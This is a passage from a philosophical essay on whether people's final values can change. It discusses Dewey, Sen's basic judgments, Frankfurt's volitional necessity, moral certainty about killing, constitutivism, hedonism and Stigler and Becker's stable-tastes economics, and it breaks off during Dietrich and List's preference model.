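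The first statement doesn't give the coherence view much support either, because a person can question a value without giving it up. The walker might ask twenty times whether suffering is bad, consult all her other values, and conclude each time that it is. Some values are also bound to survive questioning. A man who judges everything by how much pleasure it brings can ask whether pleasure is worth having, but he has only pleasure to judge it by. To show that no value is fixed, Dewey would have to show that for each value there are circumstances in which the person would actually revise it. Whether there are depends on what people are like, so logic alone can't settle it.

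Dewey argued that a person cannot use past pleasures and pains as a fixed standard for his choices, because his choices help determine what will please and hurt him later. How much an action hurts him depends partly on his character, which depends partly on what he does. A landlord who feels terrible whenever he evicts a family will probably stop feeling terrible if he evicts enough of them. If he counts only his own pleasures and pains, he may have a good reason to make himself callous. Most people would say that he had become a worse man, so they must be judging him by something besides his comfort. Dewey admitted that this was an old objection to hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good. It is less effective against someone who counts everybody's pleasures and pains equally, since the evicted families suffer however the landlord feels.

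### Whether the distinction between means and ends survives

Dewey also attacked the division of values into instrumental and intrinsic. He argued that every end is also a means, because whatever a person achieves has further effects, and that people have to live through the means as well as the end. He preferred to think of means and ends as earlier and later parts of one continuous activity.

The distinction between means and ends survives this criticism. A woman's singing may wake her neighbours, but she doesn't value singing as a means to waking them. The relation between means and ends also runs one way. Someone with toothache goes to the dentist because she wants to be rid of the pain. The thought of the drill may put her off going, but it doesn't explain why she wants relief, and she doesn't value drilling as much as relief. Dewey's account works better for means that become part of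 the end, as bricks become part of a house, than for means like scaffolding, which builders remove when they finish. Much of what people want takes dull or painful work that doesn't resemble the end.

It is not clear that Dewey meant to abolish the distinction. In the chapter "Educational Values" of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he matches prizing to intrinsic value and appraising to instrumental value. He also says that arithmetic, as much as poetry, should at some time be good "on its own account", and that pupils who never appreciate it this way will be less able to use it for other things.

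McDonald concludes in *Dewey's Theory of Values* that Dewey refined the idea of intrinsic value rather than abandoning it. On this reading, people enjoy some things for themselves but still have to judge whether those things are good on the whole. Sweets, for example, are enjoyable but bad for the teeth. Even health is not an absolute end. People form a general idea of health as a good by dealing with many particular illnesses, and then use that idea to help them deal with the next one.

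Dewey rejected the idea that things have value in themselves, whatever their relations to anything else. Korsgaard's two distinctions show how he could still accept that people value some things as ends. In *Normative Pragmatic Selfhood*, Johnson (2019) takes this combination from Dewey and Kant and argues that persons have extrinsic value even though they can value themselves as ends.

A more serious difficulty concerns Dewey's replacement for fixed ends. He held that a value judgment succeeds if acting on it solves the person's problem, but a burglar who finds a way to silence an alarm has solved a problem too. Dewey could answer that the burglar should consider the wider consequences, including those for the people he robs, but Dewey would then need to say what makes some consequences better than others. Richardson (1998), in *Truth and Ends in Dewey's Pragmatism*, argues that Dewey struggled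 with the role of final ends for most of his career and never resolved it satisfactorily. At various times Dewey recommended growth, the cultivation of interests and a unified organisation of activity. These look very much like final ends, yet he was reluctant to admit that he had any. Richardson thinks a pragmatist can accept final ends without giving up the main themes of Dewey's philosophy, particularly if they guide inquiry rather than name a quantity to maximise.

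If Dewey admitted growth as a final end, he would move only slightly closer to the layered view. Growth is so general that a person could keep it as an end while changing her career, her religion and most of her friends, and nobody could work out her other values from it. It is more like the lasting process in the process view than like an end such as avoiding pain.

### Making a vague end definite

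Later philosophers tried to explain how people can reason about ends they already hold for their own sake. Aurel Kolnai argued in the 1960s that people deliberate about ends as well as means, and David Wiggins developed a similar idea in the 1970s through a reading of Aristotle. Wiggins pointed out that someone often starts with only a vague description of what he wants. The hard part is working out what would count as getting it, which he must do before he can look for the means.

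Richardson's book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) builds a theory on this process, which he calls specification. Specifying an end means adding relevant detail, such as what, when, how or for whom, so that anything that satisfies the new end also satisfies the old one. For example, "learn a language" could become "learn enough Portuguese to talk to my neighbours", since anyone who does the second has also done the first.

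A man with a newborn daughter wants to be a good parent. He decides this means earning enough that she always has what she needs. By the time she is six, he seldom gets home before she is asleep, and she has stopped telling him about school. He thinks again and decides that being a good parent to this child means eating dinner with her on weekdays and knowing what worries her, even if he earns less.

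Whether he has replaced his old end or only understands it better depends on which end we mean. He still wants to be a good parent, as he did at the start, and now has a better idea of what that involves. But he has replaced the end of earning plenty. Eating dinner with his daughter is not a more detailed way of earning plenty, and he could do it on a salary that his younger self would have thought a failure.

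"Be a good parent" has too little content for the rest of the father's values to derive from it, though a defender of the layered view might say it was the bottom layer all along. It does have some fixed content, since he couldn't decide that being a good parent meant ignoring his daughter and playing golf. But another father could want to be a good parent just as much, know the same facts, and settle on long weekends together instead of weekday dinners. Richardson says people should choose the specification that fits best with their other ends and commitments. His theory is something of a compromise, since people start from vague final ends, as the layered view says, but fill them in by the mutual adjustment that the coherence view describes.

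Specifying an end can change what a person will accept, even when it doesn't replace the end. Before he settled on weekday dinners, the father would have been happy with a job that kept him away from Monday to Thursday and left him three free days. Now he would turn it down. If he says that three days a week would never have been enough, he believes he has discovered something about being a parent. But he might say instead that the family simply had to settle on some arrangement. In that case he has made a decision, and the job's schedule would have fit his old end equally well.

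### Learning from experience what is worth wanting

Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) describes a way of acquiring ends that need not begin with a vague one. In ordinary induction, people draw general conclusions from particular observations. Someone whose bus has been late every Friday for months expects it to be late this Friday. Millgram argues that people similarly learn what is worth wanting by trying things, noticing how they turn out, and drawing general conclusions that guide later choices. He counts pleasure and displeasure as part of the evidence.

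Millgram argues that people need to learn like this. Nobody grows up with ends that suit every situation she will meet, so a person who could reason only about means would do badly in unfamiliar ones. People also can't adopt a desire just because having it would be useful. If a rich eccentric offered the father a thousand pounds to want a garden gnome, he could buy one, but he couldn't start wanting it simply by deciding to. Millgram takes this as a sign that desires are answerable to reasons, in roughly the way beliefs are.

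Suppose the father also signs his daughter up for violin lessons, because he thinks that good parents do. The Saturday lessons are tense, and both are relieved when they end. On Sundays they cook together without much of a plan, and he notices that he looks forward to it all week. After some months he concludes, from experience rather than from the meaning of "good parent", that unhurried time with her is worth having for its own sake.

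The father treats his enjoyment as evidence that the time with his daughter is worth having. He could discount that evidence if he realised that he had mostly been enjoying the wine he drank while cooking. His conclusion could also be too general, as inductive conclusions often are, because his daughter may feel differently about cooking with him when she is fourteen. Someone who believes that people reason only about means will say that he always wanted to enjoy himself and has now found out what he enjoys, which is an ordinary fact about causes and leaves his final value unchanged. But a good radio programme might put him in just as good a mood, and he wouldn't give up his Sundays for it.

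In this case, it is harder to tell whether he has replaced his old end or come to understand it better. Suppose the girl's grandmother moves in and is much better than he is at noticing what worries the girl. When his daughter was born, this would have hurt him, because he wanted to be the good parent himself. Now he is just glad that someone notices. He seems to care less than he did about being a good parent and more about how his daughter is doing.

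He might say instead that he had wanted her welfare from the beginning without realising it. To check this, we would need to know how he would have reacted back then if he had known everything he knows now. But he learned much of it by living with his daughter for years, and those years may also have changed what he cares about. A friend could have told him when he first became a father that he would come to love their Sundays, but this probably wouldn't have taught him what he learned from spending them with her. So we may never know whether he discovered an old end or acquired a new one.

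## Values that no new fact or argument would change

Dewey thought that no value was safe from revision. One way to look for exceptions is to imagine a person's beliefs about the world changing and ask which of her values would stay the same. In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), Amartya Sen called a value judgment basic to a person if no conceivable change in her factual beliefs would make her revise it, and non-basic if some change would.

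Suppose a man says that an economy is doing better whenever national income, measured at constant prices, goes up. Sen would ask whether he would still say so if the poor had become poorer and the rich much richer. If he takes it back, his judgment was non-basic. But if no situation, even one he has not thought of, would persuade him that killing a human being is justified, his judgment against killing is basic.

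In Sen's main example, an adviser says that the government should not let the money supply grow faster than national output because that would cause inflation. If a colleague convinces her that this theory is wrong, she no longer has that reason for her advice, and she may fall back on the judgment that the government should do nothing that causes inflation. That judgment may also rest on a factual belief, such as that inflation wipes out pensioners' savings. If she then learns that their savings are safe, she will fall back again. Sen thought that one might hope to reach some basic judgments by repeating this process.

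This resembles Hume's chain from exercise to pain, but Hume's chain stops when a person has no further purpose to give, while Sen's stops only when no fact would make a difference. The collector who cherishes Lincoln's pen for its own sake has no further purpose to give, yet he would change his mind if he learned that the pen was a replica. A judgment can also be basic even though it rests on another judgment. Someone may think it wrong to torture people on Tuesdays only because she thinks it wrong to torture them at all, but if no fact could change her mind about the general rule, none could change her mind about Tuesdays.

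Sen also distinguished basic judgments from what he called compulsive ones, which commit a person to a choice regardless of any reasons against it. Most judgments are weaker, so someone can call one coat nicer than another and still buy the second because it is cheaper. A basic judgment can also be outweighed. A woman might think pain is bad in all conceivable circumstances and still go to the dentist.

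### Why nobody can prove that a judgment is basic

Sen was arguing against the view that people cannot reason about values. The economist Lionel Robbins had written that science can often help when people disagree about means, but that when they disagree about ends it is a case of "thy blood or mine". He thought, for example, that if two people disagree about the morality of charging interest, and both understand the question, they have no room for argument.

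Sen replied that Robbins had no way of knowing this. One of them may object to interest only because he believes it ruins poor borrowers, in which case evidence about poor borrowers could change his mind. Asking him whether his judgment is basic won't settle the question, because nobody has considered every conceivable set of facts. A questioner can put imaginary cases to him, and a single case that changes his mind will show that the judgment is non-basic. But even if he holds firm in a thousand cases, he may change his mind in the next. Sen concluded that some judgments are demonstrably non-basic but "no value judgment is demonstrably basic".

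The logic is easier to see in symbols. Let H(j, f) mean that the person would hold judgment j if she believed that the facts were f. Then

j is basic: ∀f H(j, f) (she would hold it whatever she believed the facts to be)

j is non-basic: ∃f ¬H(j, f) (there are some facts that would make her give it up)

One fact that would change a person's judgment is enough to prove that the judgment is non-basic, but no finite number of facts that leave it unchanged can prove that it is basic. Likewise, no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, though one black swan would refute it. This lack of proof doesn't mean that a black swan exists, and Sen's argument doesn't mean that some fact would change each of a person's values.

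Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, reads Sen as arguing in effect that nobody can verify that a judgment is basic. Dewey said the whole idea of basic judgments was wrong, but on Putnam's reading Sen never quite went that far. The layered view is false if Dewey was right, but if only Sen was right, it may be true even though its defenders can't prove that any particular value belongs to the bottom layer.

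We can have evidence that no new fact or argument would change a person's value. If a woman condemns torture in a hundred varied cases, that is some evidence, and it is stronger if somebody chose the cases to be as difficult for her as possible. Experiments that challenge people's values can add to this evidence, although people may judge an imaginary case differently from a real one.

Robbins's position is harder to defend than the layered view, because he needed to know in advance which disagreements were about basic judgments. Putnam concludes that, in practice, it is dangerous to assume that facts are irrelevant to any important dispute about values. This is good advice even if some judgments are basic, since the people in a dispute can't be sure that theirs are.

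Sen's definition also assumes that one can tell a change in factual belief from a change in values. Putnam thinks the two are often too entangled to separate. Words such as "courageous" and "barbarous" describe and evaluate at once, and he argues that one can't split them into a neutral description plus approval or disapproval. Suppose a man admires his friend's courage in riding a motorbike along a sea wall, and later comes to see the ride as rash. It is hard to say whether he has learned a fact about the ride or changed his mind about what deserves admiration. Sen's test works better for the money supply, where the disputed belief is plainly factual.

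A basic judgment can still change, because the definition rules out only changes that come from new factual beliefs. A person might give up a basic judgment after a stroke, after twenty years of marriage to someone who disagrees with it, or after noticing that it conflicts with something else she cares about.

### Writing the facts into the value

A defender of the layered view can make any judgment basic by writing the relevant facts into it. The adviser could say, "If raising the money supply faster than output causes inflation, and inflation makes pensioners poor, then the government should not raise it that fast." When she learns that the theory is wrong, she can keep this judgment, because only its "if" part is false.

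The same trick works for all her judgments together. Take every complete description of the facts, f₁, f₂ and so on, and let J(f) be what she would judge if she believed f. Her values then form a list:

If f₁, then J(f₁)

If f₂, then J(f₂)

and so on. When she learns something new, she can ignore the lines that no longer apply, but she doesn't have to alter any of them. The complete list is therefore basic by construction. We can prove this without knowing what is on the list, so it is an exception to Sen's conclusion, if a rather trivial one. The utility function of Yudkowsky's idealised decider is a list of this sort, with numbers in place of verdicts.

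Anyone who would reach a verdict in every case has such a list, including someone whose values support one another as the coherence view describes, and even someone who judges each case by whim. So although the list seems to fit the layered view, because new facts can't change it and all of a person's particular judgments follow from it, its existence gives us no reason to prefer one view to another.

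The list also gets the order of reasons backwards, because the adviser's verdicts determine what belongs on it. When she meets a new case, she thinks about pensioners, fairness and so on until she reaches a verdict, rather than looking up the right line. In some cases she may not have a verdict yet, like the man in the clothes shop who had never considered how much his future tastes should count.

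It is more informative to ask how far the list could be shortened. If twenty yes-or-no facts bear on the adviser's judgments, they can combine in 2²⁰ ways, so the list has 1,048,576 lines. A single sentence will generate all of them if she cares only about the total amount of pleasure. She may need a great many sentences if she cares about savings, fairness and keeping promises, and how much each matters depends on the others. On the layered view, a few short rules generate each person's list, and that person would recognise the rules as their reasons. This could be false, and the existence of a list is no evidence for it.

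Even a short list of these values might not last. Before his first eviction, Dewey's landlord might say that evicting a family would still be wrong if it no longer upset him, and that he would have become a worse man. After fifty evictions, he might consider the same case and say that there is nothing wrong with it.

One could try to repair the list by including his history in it, with entries such as, "If I have evicted fifty families, then I will see nothing wrong with it." Then no change in what he thinks would count as a change in his values, because every possible future would already be on the list. But this list would be a forecast of how experience would affect him, and the younger man would be appalled by some of it. Only the way he responds to experience would stay the same, which is close to the process view.

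### What people cannot bring themselves to do

Philosophers have also looked for fixed values among the things that people find they cannot do. Martin Luther is said to have told his accusers, "Here I stand; I can do no other." *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* points out that neither logic nor any physical cause prevented him from doing otherwise, and that he knew it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used Luther to illustrate what he called volitional necessity, in which a person cannot bring herself to will something and endorses that limit on her will.

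Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, discusses Hume's remark that a man could prefer the end of the world to a scratch on his finger without being irrational. Frankfurt agrees that the man need not have made any mistake in logic. But we would call him crazy, and Frankfurt thinks we would mean it literally, because the man has a defect of the will. Normal people don't weigh the world against the finger, and anyone who had to think it over would have something wrong with him. Frankfurt calls such a choice unthinkable, though it is still conceivable, unlike a round square, because anyone can describe what the man would be choosing.

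Suppose a widow decides, for good financial reasons, to sell her farm, but finds that she can't sign the contract. She is relieved, because she now sees how much the farm means to her. Her neighbour can't sign contracts either, but only because writing in front of strangers gives her panic attacks, which she would love to be rid of. Frankfurt would say that the widow is stopped by her own will, while the neighbour is stopped by something outside her will, as an addict is.

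Frankfurt admits that people are usually ambivalent about what they love, but for simplicity he stipulates that the lovers in his theory never are. The widow spent months deciding to sell, so she doesn't fit that description.

Frankfurt thinks everyone shares some volitional necessities. People can't help caring about staying alive, avoiding crippling injury and chronic suffering, having some contact with others, and not being bored forever. He suggests that natural selection made us love living, and says we need no further reason to want to go on. He thinks people look for projects because they intend to go on living and would prefer not to be bored, and that the philosopher Bernard Williams had this backwards when he proposed that a person's projects give her a reason to live. Many of people's more detailed interests arise from these shared concerns, so this part of Frankfurt's theory is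 close to the layered view.

Frankfurt writes that no rational person could ever pursue death, disability or misery purely for its own sake, and that the constraints that rule this out "never change". His definitions partly protect this claim from counterexamples, because he would say that anyone who came to love misery for its own sake was no longer rational in the relevant sense.

Frankfurt's claim also allows a person to choose death in order to escape pain. It doesn't rule out indifference either, although he says elsewhere in the lectures that people can't be wholly indifferent to these things. He describes severely depressed people whose lives have no momentum and who need a special push to carry on, which suggests that people can come close. Many people fall into this state and later recover, so the love of living can fade and return within a single life, even if nobody comes to love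 death. Frankfurt is also cautious about the human species. He writes that people think of the moral law as timeless because they suppose, "rightly or wrongly", that the most basic features of the human will cannot change.

Other volitional necessities belong to particular people, such as the widow's love for her farm. Frankfurt accepts that these come and go, but he denies that she can end hers by deciding to. If she loves the farm wholeheartedly, she won't take steps to love it less, even if she knows of steps that would work, because she has no desire to love it less. Twelve years later, with bad knees and her children settled in the city, she may readily sign the contract, having stopped loving the farm without ever deciding to.

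Time, circumstances or new facts can change a value that its owner cannot change by trying. Frankfurt says that a person's love may turn out to have been misguided because its object is not what she thought. Such a love is non-basic in Sen's sense, even if giving it up feels impossible.

In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm thinks that people have more control than this. He argues that the freedom to change what one cares about is central to being a person, and that emotions help determine what people value. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* disputes another of Frankfurt's claims, that unless people discovered limits to what they could care about, their decisions would be arbitrary and their wills too empty to be their own. If that paper is right, a person can govern her own life without a core of values that she cannot revise.

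The limit Frankfurt describes is psychological, but he thinks that what people can't help caring about also determines what they have reason to do. He supports this with a regress argument. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so we have to ask what makes that difference important, and so on. He thinks the questions can stop only at what the person cares about. Like Hume's regress argument, this one takes us only to what the widow cares about now, which may not be what she cares about in twelve years.

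### Certainty that killing is wrong

The philosopher G. E. Moore once held up his hands in front of an audience and claimed to know that they existed. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in the notes published as *On Certainty*, thought that "know" was the wrong word. Someone who knows a thing can usually say how she knows it, but any evidence Moore could give that his hands existed would be less certain than their existence. People take such things for granted, and when they doubt or check other things in ordinary life, they depend on doing so, as a door depends on its hinges.

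Pleasants (2015), in *If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is*, argues that some moral beliefs would withstand any new fact or argument. His main example is the belief that killing an innocent person who threatens nobody is wrong, unless there is a special excuse or justification. If a colleague remarked over lunch that it was wrong to kill people, everyone would wonder why he had said it. Some philosophers have tried to explain what makes killing wrong, and one recent proposal is that it leaves the victim with a universal and irreversible disability. Pleasants finds that audiences usually laugh when he reads out such explanations. He accepts that the explanations are true but thinks they sound absurd given the gravity of killing.

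If something sounds strange to say, that shows people take it for granted now, but they may not always do so. Pleasants notes that people in the past did not believe that every human head contains a brain, though nobody now would think of checking. Wittgenstein gave the example of his own certainty that he had never been on the moon, but an astronaut might not be able to say the same. Being unable to give reasons for a moral certainty also doesn't show that it can't change. The person who loved gossip had no reason for loving it either, but still found a reason against it.

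Some philosophers who accept Wittgenstein's account of our certainty that we have hands and brains doubt that it extends to morality. Stefan Rummens points out that a man who is certain that people have no wings cannot jump out of a window and fly away, whereas a murderer can break a rule that he accepts. Pleasants replies that moral certainty is about what people should not do, rather than what they cannot do, so a murderer can be certain that killing is wrong while he kills. Moral certainty is therefore a different sort of limit from the one Frankfurt describes, which made the widow unable to sign the contract.

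A harder objection is that moral certainties are local, as Rummens and Robert Brice argue. Brice adds that societies differ over who counts as innocent, or even as a person. Nazi Germany murdered millions, and many societies have bought and sold slaves. Pleasants answers that people in these societies were still certain that killing was wrong but learned to make far more exceptions. Many Germans came to regard whole groups as dangerous and less than persons. Slave owners could see that slaves suffered and still think slavery natural. Pleasants compares them with people today who feel sorry for the starving in other countries and quickly change the subject.

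Pleasants argues that the certainty survives, citing the physical revulsion that Heinrich Himmler and Adolf Eichmann felt at mass killings they thought justified. This evidence is ambiguous. A medical student may faint at her first dissection without thinking that dissection is wrong. Himmler may likewise have been revolted by watching people die without being certain, deep down, that he was doing wrong.

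If so many exceptions are allowed that a pacifist and a concentration camp guard can share this certainty, it also determines very little about what either of them will do or approve of. Any change in a person's morals could count as a change in the exceptions, just as one could add any change in the landlord to his list. Pleasants rightly points out that people can be sure about plain cases without being able to say exactly where a concept stops applying. But almost anyone other than the guard would see his victims as plain examples of innocent people, not borderline cases.

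Sen's distinctions suggest a more defensible version. Most people think killing is sometimes justified, as in self-defence, so their judgment against it is non-basic by Sen's test. But someone who accepts killing in self-defence can still think that the attacker's death counts against it. That judgment could survive every change in her factual beliefs, even though other considerations often outweigh it. This version fits quite well with Pleasants's observation that people recoil even from killings they accept, but it still faces difficult cases. A man whose mother is dying in agony and begging for help to die may think her death would be a mercy and that nothing about it counts against helping her.

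Pleasants presents moral certainty as a normative limit, but he thinks it comes from human nature. He compares it to an innate disposition but leaves open whether biology or life in society produces it. He expects the central conviction to stay much the same throughout history, but the exceptions people accept can change within a few years. In Nazi Germany, the killing began with disabled children whose parents had asked for it and ended with the death camps.

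### Aims that come with acting

Constitutivists argue that acting at all involves having certain aims. They often compare acting to playing chess. A player has to move her bishops diagonally and try to checkmate her opponent, or she isn't playing chess. Christine Korsgaard thinks that to act is to constitute oneself, which means becoming a single, unified person whose actions are her own. J. David Velleman thinks that agents aim to make sense to themselves. That would explain why a man who forgets halfway upstairs what he came for tends to stop until he remembers. Clark describes Velleman's strategy as explaining first how practical reason can be objective and then how it supports morality.

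Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, says constitutivists must show both that the norms of rationality and morality follow from the nature of agency and that people have no choice about being agents. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, attacked the claim that agency is not optional. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim agents are supposed to have. When a constitutivist tells her that she isn't really acting, she answers, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent." The rules of chess have authority only over people who have a reason to play. Likewise, to show that the shmagent is making a mistake, the constitutivist would need to give her a reason to be an agent, and that reason could not come from the rules of agency. Millgram, who argued that people learn from experience what is worth wanting, had already noticed that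 constitutivism might face this kind of challenge.

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in that it includes other activities. Someone who plays chess, gives it up or wonders whether to take up bridge is acting in each case. People also can't step outside agency to assess it. A chess player can stop playing and ask whether chess is worth her time, but asking whether agency is worth her time means looking for reasons, which is something agents do. So a shmagent who argues with a constitutivist is already an agent. A person can stop being an agent by falling asleep or dying, even on purpose, but she is still an agent while she decides whether to do it.

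This is a good answer to a shmagent who argues, but it may not give her a reason to care about the aims of agency. She may be like a prisoner whose guards make him play chess all day and count each of his complaints as a move. He can't complain without playing, but his complaint may still be fair, and nothing in his situation gives him a reason to play well. Ferrero himself says that all reflection on agency takes place within it, but that agents who reflect may not find agency justified.

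In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch compared his challenge with sceptical arguments about knowledge and considered how far it depends on the details of each constitutivist theory. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have greatly overestimated the force of the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where agency's norm gets its authority. In *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (2018), Paakkunainen argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a mother has reasons to feed her child whether or not she had any reason to become a mother.

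Enoch questions the authority of these aims, and he could be right even if everyone who acts has them. The limit would then be logical, because a creature without the aims would not count as acting. It also couldn't shift during a person's lifetime, since she would have the aims for as long as she acted.

But aims that every agent shares can't explain much about any particular agent. Ferrero mentions critics who think agency is too thin a basis for deriving substantive norms, and it seems just as thin a basis for deriving a person's values. If nurses and burglars both aim to make sense to themselves, that aim doesn't explain why nurses look after people and burglars rob them. Velleman could answer that the aim does guide people once they have some habits and commitments. A woman who has gone to choir practice every Thursday for years will make better sense to herself if she goes this Thursday.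 But a burglar will also make better sense to himself if he keeps breaking into houses. What makes sense to each of them depends on what they already care about, and those values must have come from somewhere else.

People may not even value these constitutive aims. Ferrero notes that Velleman once thought the aim of agency operated in the workings of a person's mind, below the level of the person herself. If so, a woman who leaves her church at forty and devotes herself to politics may have had the same constitutive aim throughout, without ever caring about it as she cared about God.

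## Redescribing every value as serving another

The runner sings in a choir, and would say she does it because she loves singing. Some philosophers would answer that she sings for the pleasure it gives her, and that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake. Some economists have likewise traced the many things people want to a few tastes that everybody shares. If either group were right, something like the layered view would be true, but the bottom layer would be much smaller than people think, and most people would be wrong about what is in it.

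### Pleasure as the only end

Psychological hedonism is the theory that each person's only final values are getting pleasure and avoiding pain for herself. It is the best-known form of psychological egoism, the broader theory that people ultimately want only their own good. Both theories describe what people want and don't imply that they ought to want it.

Thomas Hobbes, whom many readers have taken for an egoist, once gave sixpence to an old beggar in London. According to his friend John Aubrey, a clergyman asked whether he would have done so if Christ had not commanded it. Hobbes said yes, because the old man's misery pained him and the money eased them both.

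A hedonist would say that Hobbes gave away the sixpence to relieve his own distress. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, answered this kind of explanation in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). Seeing the beggar could distress Hobbes in this way only if he already cared how the beggar was. More generally, much of people's pleasure comes from getting something they wanted, so the desire has to come first. Revenge, for example, pleases only someone with a grudge. Someone who cared only about pleasure would therefore find few things to take pleasure in.

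Butler also answered a simpler argument for egoism, that whatever a person wants, the desire and its satisfaction are his own. This is true of every possible desire, so it can't show that people's desires are selfish. When a mother wants her son to recover, for example, the desire is hers, but what she wants is his recovery.

The philosopher Elliott Sober objected in the 1990s that Butler's main argument doesn't refute hedonism, because a person might want something only for the pleasure it brings. Suppose a woman moves to a new town where her colleagues talk about the local football team all week. She thinks Saturdays would be more fun if she cared who won, so she goes to some matches and learns the players' names until she does care. Her pleasure when the team scores depends on her wanting it to score, as Butler said, but she has that desire because she was looking for pleasure.

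To count her as a hedonist, though, we would have to say that she still wants the team to score only as a means to her own pleasure. Then a goal pleases her only because she wants it, and she wants it only because it will please her. This is like the circle in the regress argument where any number fits, because she could consistently care passionately about goals or not care at all. Something else has to determine how much she wants them, and the obvious explanation is that she has come to care about the team.

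Butler's reply works less well for pleasures that need no earlier desire. A warm bath feels good even to someone who hadn't wanted one, and a hedonist could try to explain everything else people want by simple pleasures like this. But it is hard to see how that would explain why Hobbes gave money to the beggar, since he could have avoided the pain of seeing him without giving anything, by crossing the road.

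The psychologist Daniel Batson used the same idea in experiments from the 1980s onwards. Participants watched a young woman who seemed to be getting painful electric shocks, and they could offer to take her place. If they refused, some could leave early and others had to keep watching. Most participants who felt sympathy for her offered to take her place even when they were free to leave. A hedonist might reply that they expected to feel guilty afterwards if they left, or proud if they helped. Batson tested some of these replies too, but a hedonist who decides after the fact how much pleasure each person expected can always find another.

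In a more recent version of hedonism, people needn't be thinking about pleasure. *Contra hard moral anti-realism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the word "valence" for how good or bad an experience feels. People who try to calculate valence directly often do badly, so they follow rules of thumb that tend to improve it in the long run. The post claims that values began as such rules. It concludes that if someone values anything else for its own sake, then probably either a process without feelings has altered her values at some point, or the thing she values is a means to improving somebody's valence.

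If the first possibility is true, she has a final value besides valence. If natural selection gave her a love of her children, for example, she can still love them for their own sake, just as a person can like cake without seeking the energy that made sweetness worth pursuing.

The second possibility is closer to hedonism, though the valence that matters needn't be that of the person who holds the value. But a value that began as a rule of thumb for pleasant experience may no longer be one. A man who always reaches the airport three hours early would admit, if pressed, that there is no longer any point in it, but someone who keeps a promise to a dead friend usually wouldn't agree that it was pointless just because nobody felt better for it.

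As evidence that people have similar likes and dislikes, the post offers a bet of $2,000 to $1 that anybody being waterboarded would want it to stop within three minutes. This is a safe bet, but it only shows that suffering is one of the things people want to avoid.

### Growing skill in place of changing tastes

Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) argued that economists give up too soon when they say that people have started buying something new because their tastes have changed. The paper proposed treating tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. Economists could then look for changes in prices and incomes to explain any change in what people do.

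The idea depends on distinguishing the goods people buy from the things they want, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. People produce commodities for themselves from goods, time and skill. A concertgoer, for example, uses a ticket to produce music appreciation. Nobody sells music appreciation, but it has a shadow price, which is what it costs the listener to produce a little more.

Alfred Marshall, a leading economist of the previous century, had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain this with a utility function that never changes:

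U = U(M, Z)

M is the amount of music appreciation a person gets, and Z stands for everything else. M depends on how much time she spends on music and on her "music capital", the training and experience that help her follow what she hears. Listening adds to this capital, so an experienced listener gets more out of each hour. The same amount of appreciation then takes her less time, so she chooses to have more of it.

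Some invented numbers show how this could look like a change of taste. Suppose a woman's time is worth £20 an hour, and M units of appreciation a week are always worth 40√M pounds to her. One more unit is worth about 20/√M pounds, and she will listen until this equals what a unit costs, so M = (20/cost)². An hour of listening gives her one unit as a beginner, two with experience, and later four.

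| | Units per hour | Cost of a unit | Units per week | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 | £20 | 1 | 1 |
| After two years | 2 | £10 | 4 | 2 |
| After ten years | 4 | £5 | 16 | 4 |

She now listens for four times as long, and her friends would say she has fallen in love with music. But the formula for what music is worth to her has not changed since she began.

The full theory also counts listening as an investment. If an hour today will save her £6 worth of time in later years, her first unit effectively costs £14 instead of £20. This saving shrinks as she gets older and has fewer years left to use her skill, so Stigler and Becker expect growing absorption in music to be more noticeable among the young. They explain older people's attachment to custom similarly. Learning to live in a changed world takes years, and the old have less time to benefit.

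Heroin has the opposite effect on capital, because each use makes the next one less effective. Suppose a £20 dose at first gives a man one unit of euphoria, and later only a quarter of a unit, so a unit now costs £80. If the higher cost makes him cut his euphoria only by half, he needs two doses instead of one. He uses twice as much heroin as before and gets half as much euphoria, and again his tastes haven't changed.

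Stigler and Becker treat fashion as a means to social distinction. A woman's distinction depends partly on what other people wear, so when her neighbours start dressing better, she has to spend more on clothes to keep the distinction she had. On their account, advertising persuades her, rightly or wrongly, that a product will give her more of something she already wants, without changing her tastes.

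Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove directly that tastes are stable, and they ask readers to judge the assumption by how much it explains. It does lead to some predictions, such as that a tax on a harmful addictive good should have little effect on how much addicts use, while a tax on a beneficial one should have a large effect. But nobody can see a person's music capital, and an economist who infers it from her behaviour can explain almost anything. If the woman in the table had become bored after ten concerts, he could say that listening used up her music capital. Stigler and Becker also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. The lack of one is a large gap in a theory that assumes everyone has the same tastes.

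Even if the theory is right, tickets are a means to music appreciation, which she still wants for its own sake. An economist could shorten the list of things she wants by replacing music appreciation, good conversation and so on with a single commodity called "enjoyment", but he would then need the hedonist's argument to show that enjoyment was what she had wanted all along.

The theory also implies that she had a taste for music appreciation before she had heard much music. If this means only that she was the sort of person who would come to love music, it is true, but it describes how she would respond to experience. The father was likewise the sort of person who would come to love unhurried Sundays with his daughter, and that didn't settle whether he had discovered an end he already had or acquired a new one.

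### Fixed weights and shifting attention

Tastes might also seem to change because people notice different things. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) model a person who ranks options by whichever of their properties currently motivate her, which they call "motivationally salient" properties. Her rankings depend on a weighing relation, which compares combinations of properties and stays the same when different properties become salient.

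In their main example, someone is choosing a cake, and only two properties can matter to her, whether it is sweet and whether it is healthy. Her weighing relation puts the combinations in this order:

sweet and healthy > healthy > sweet > neither

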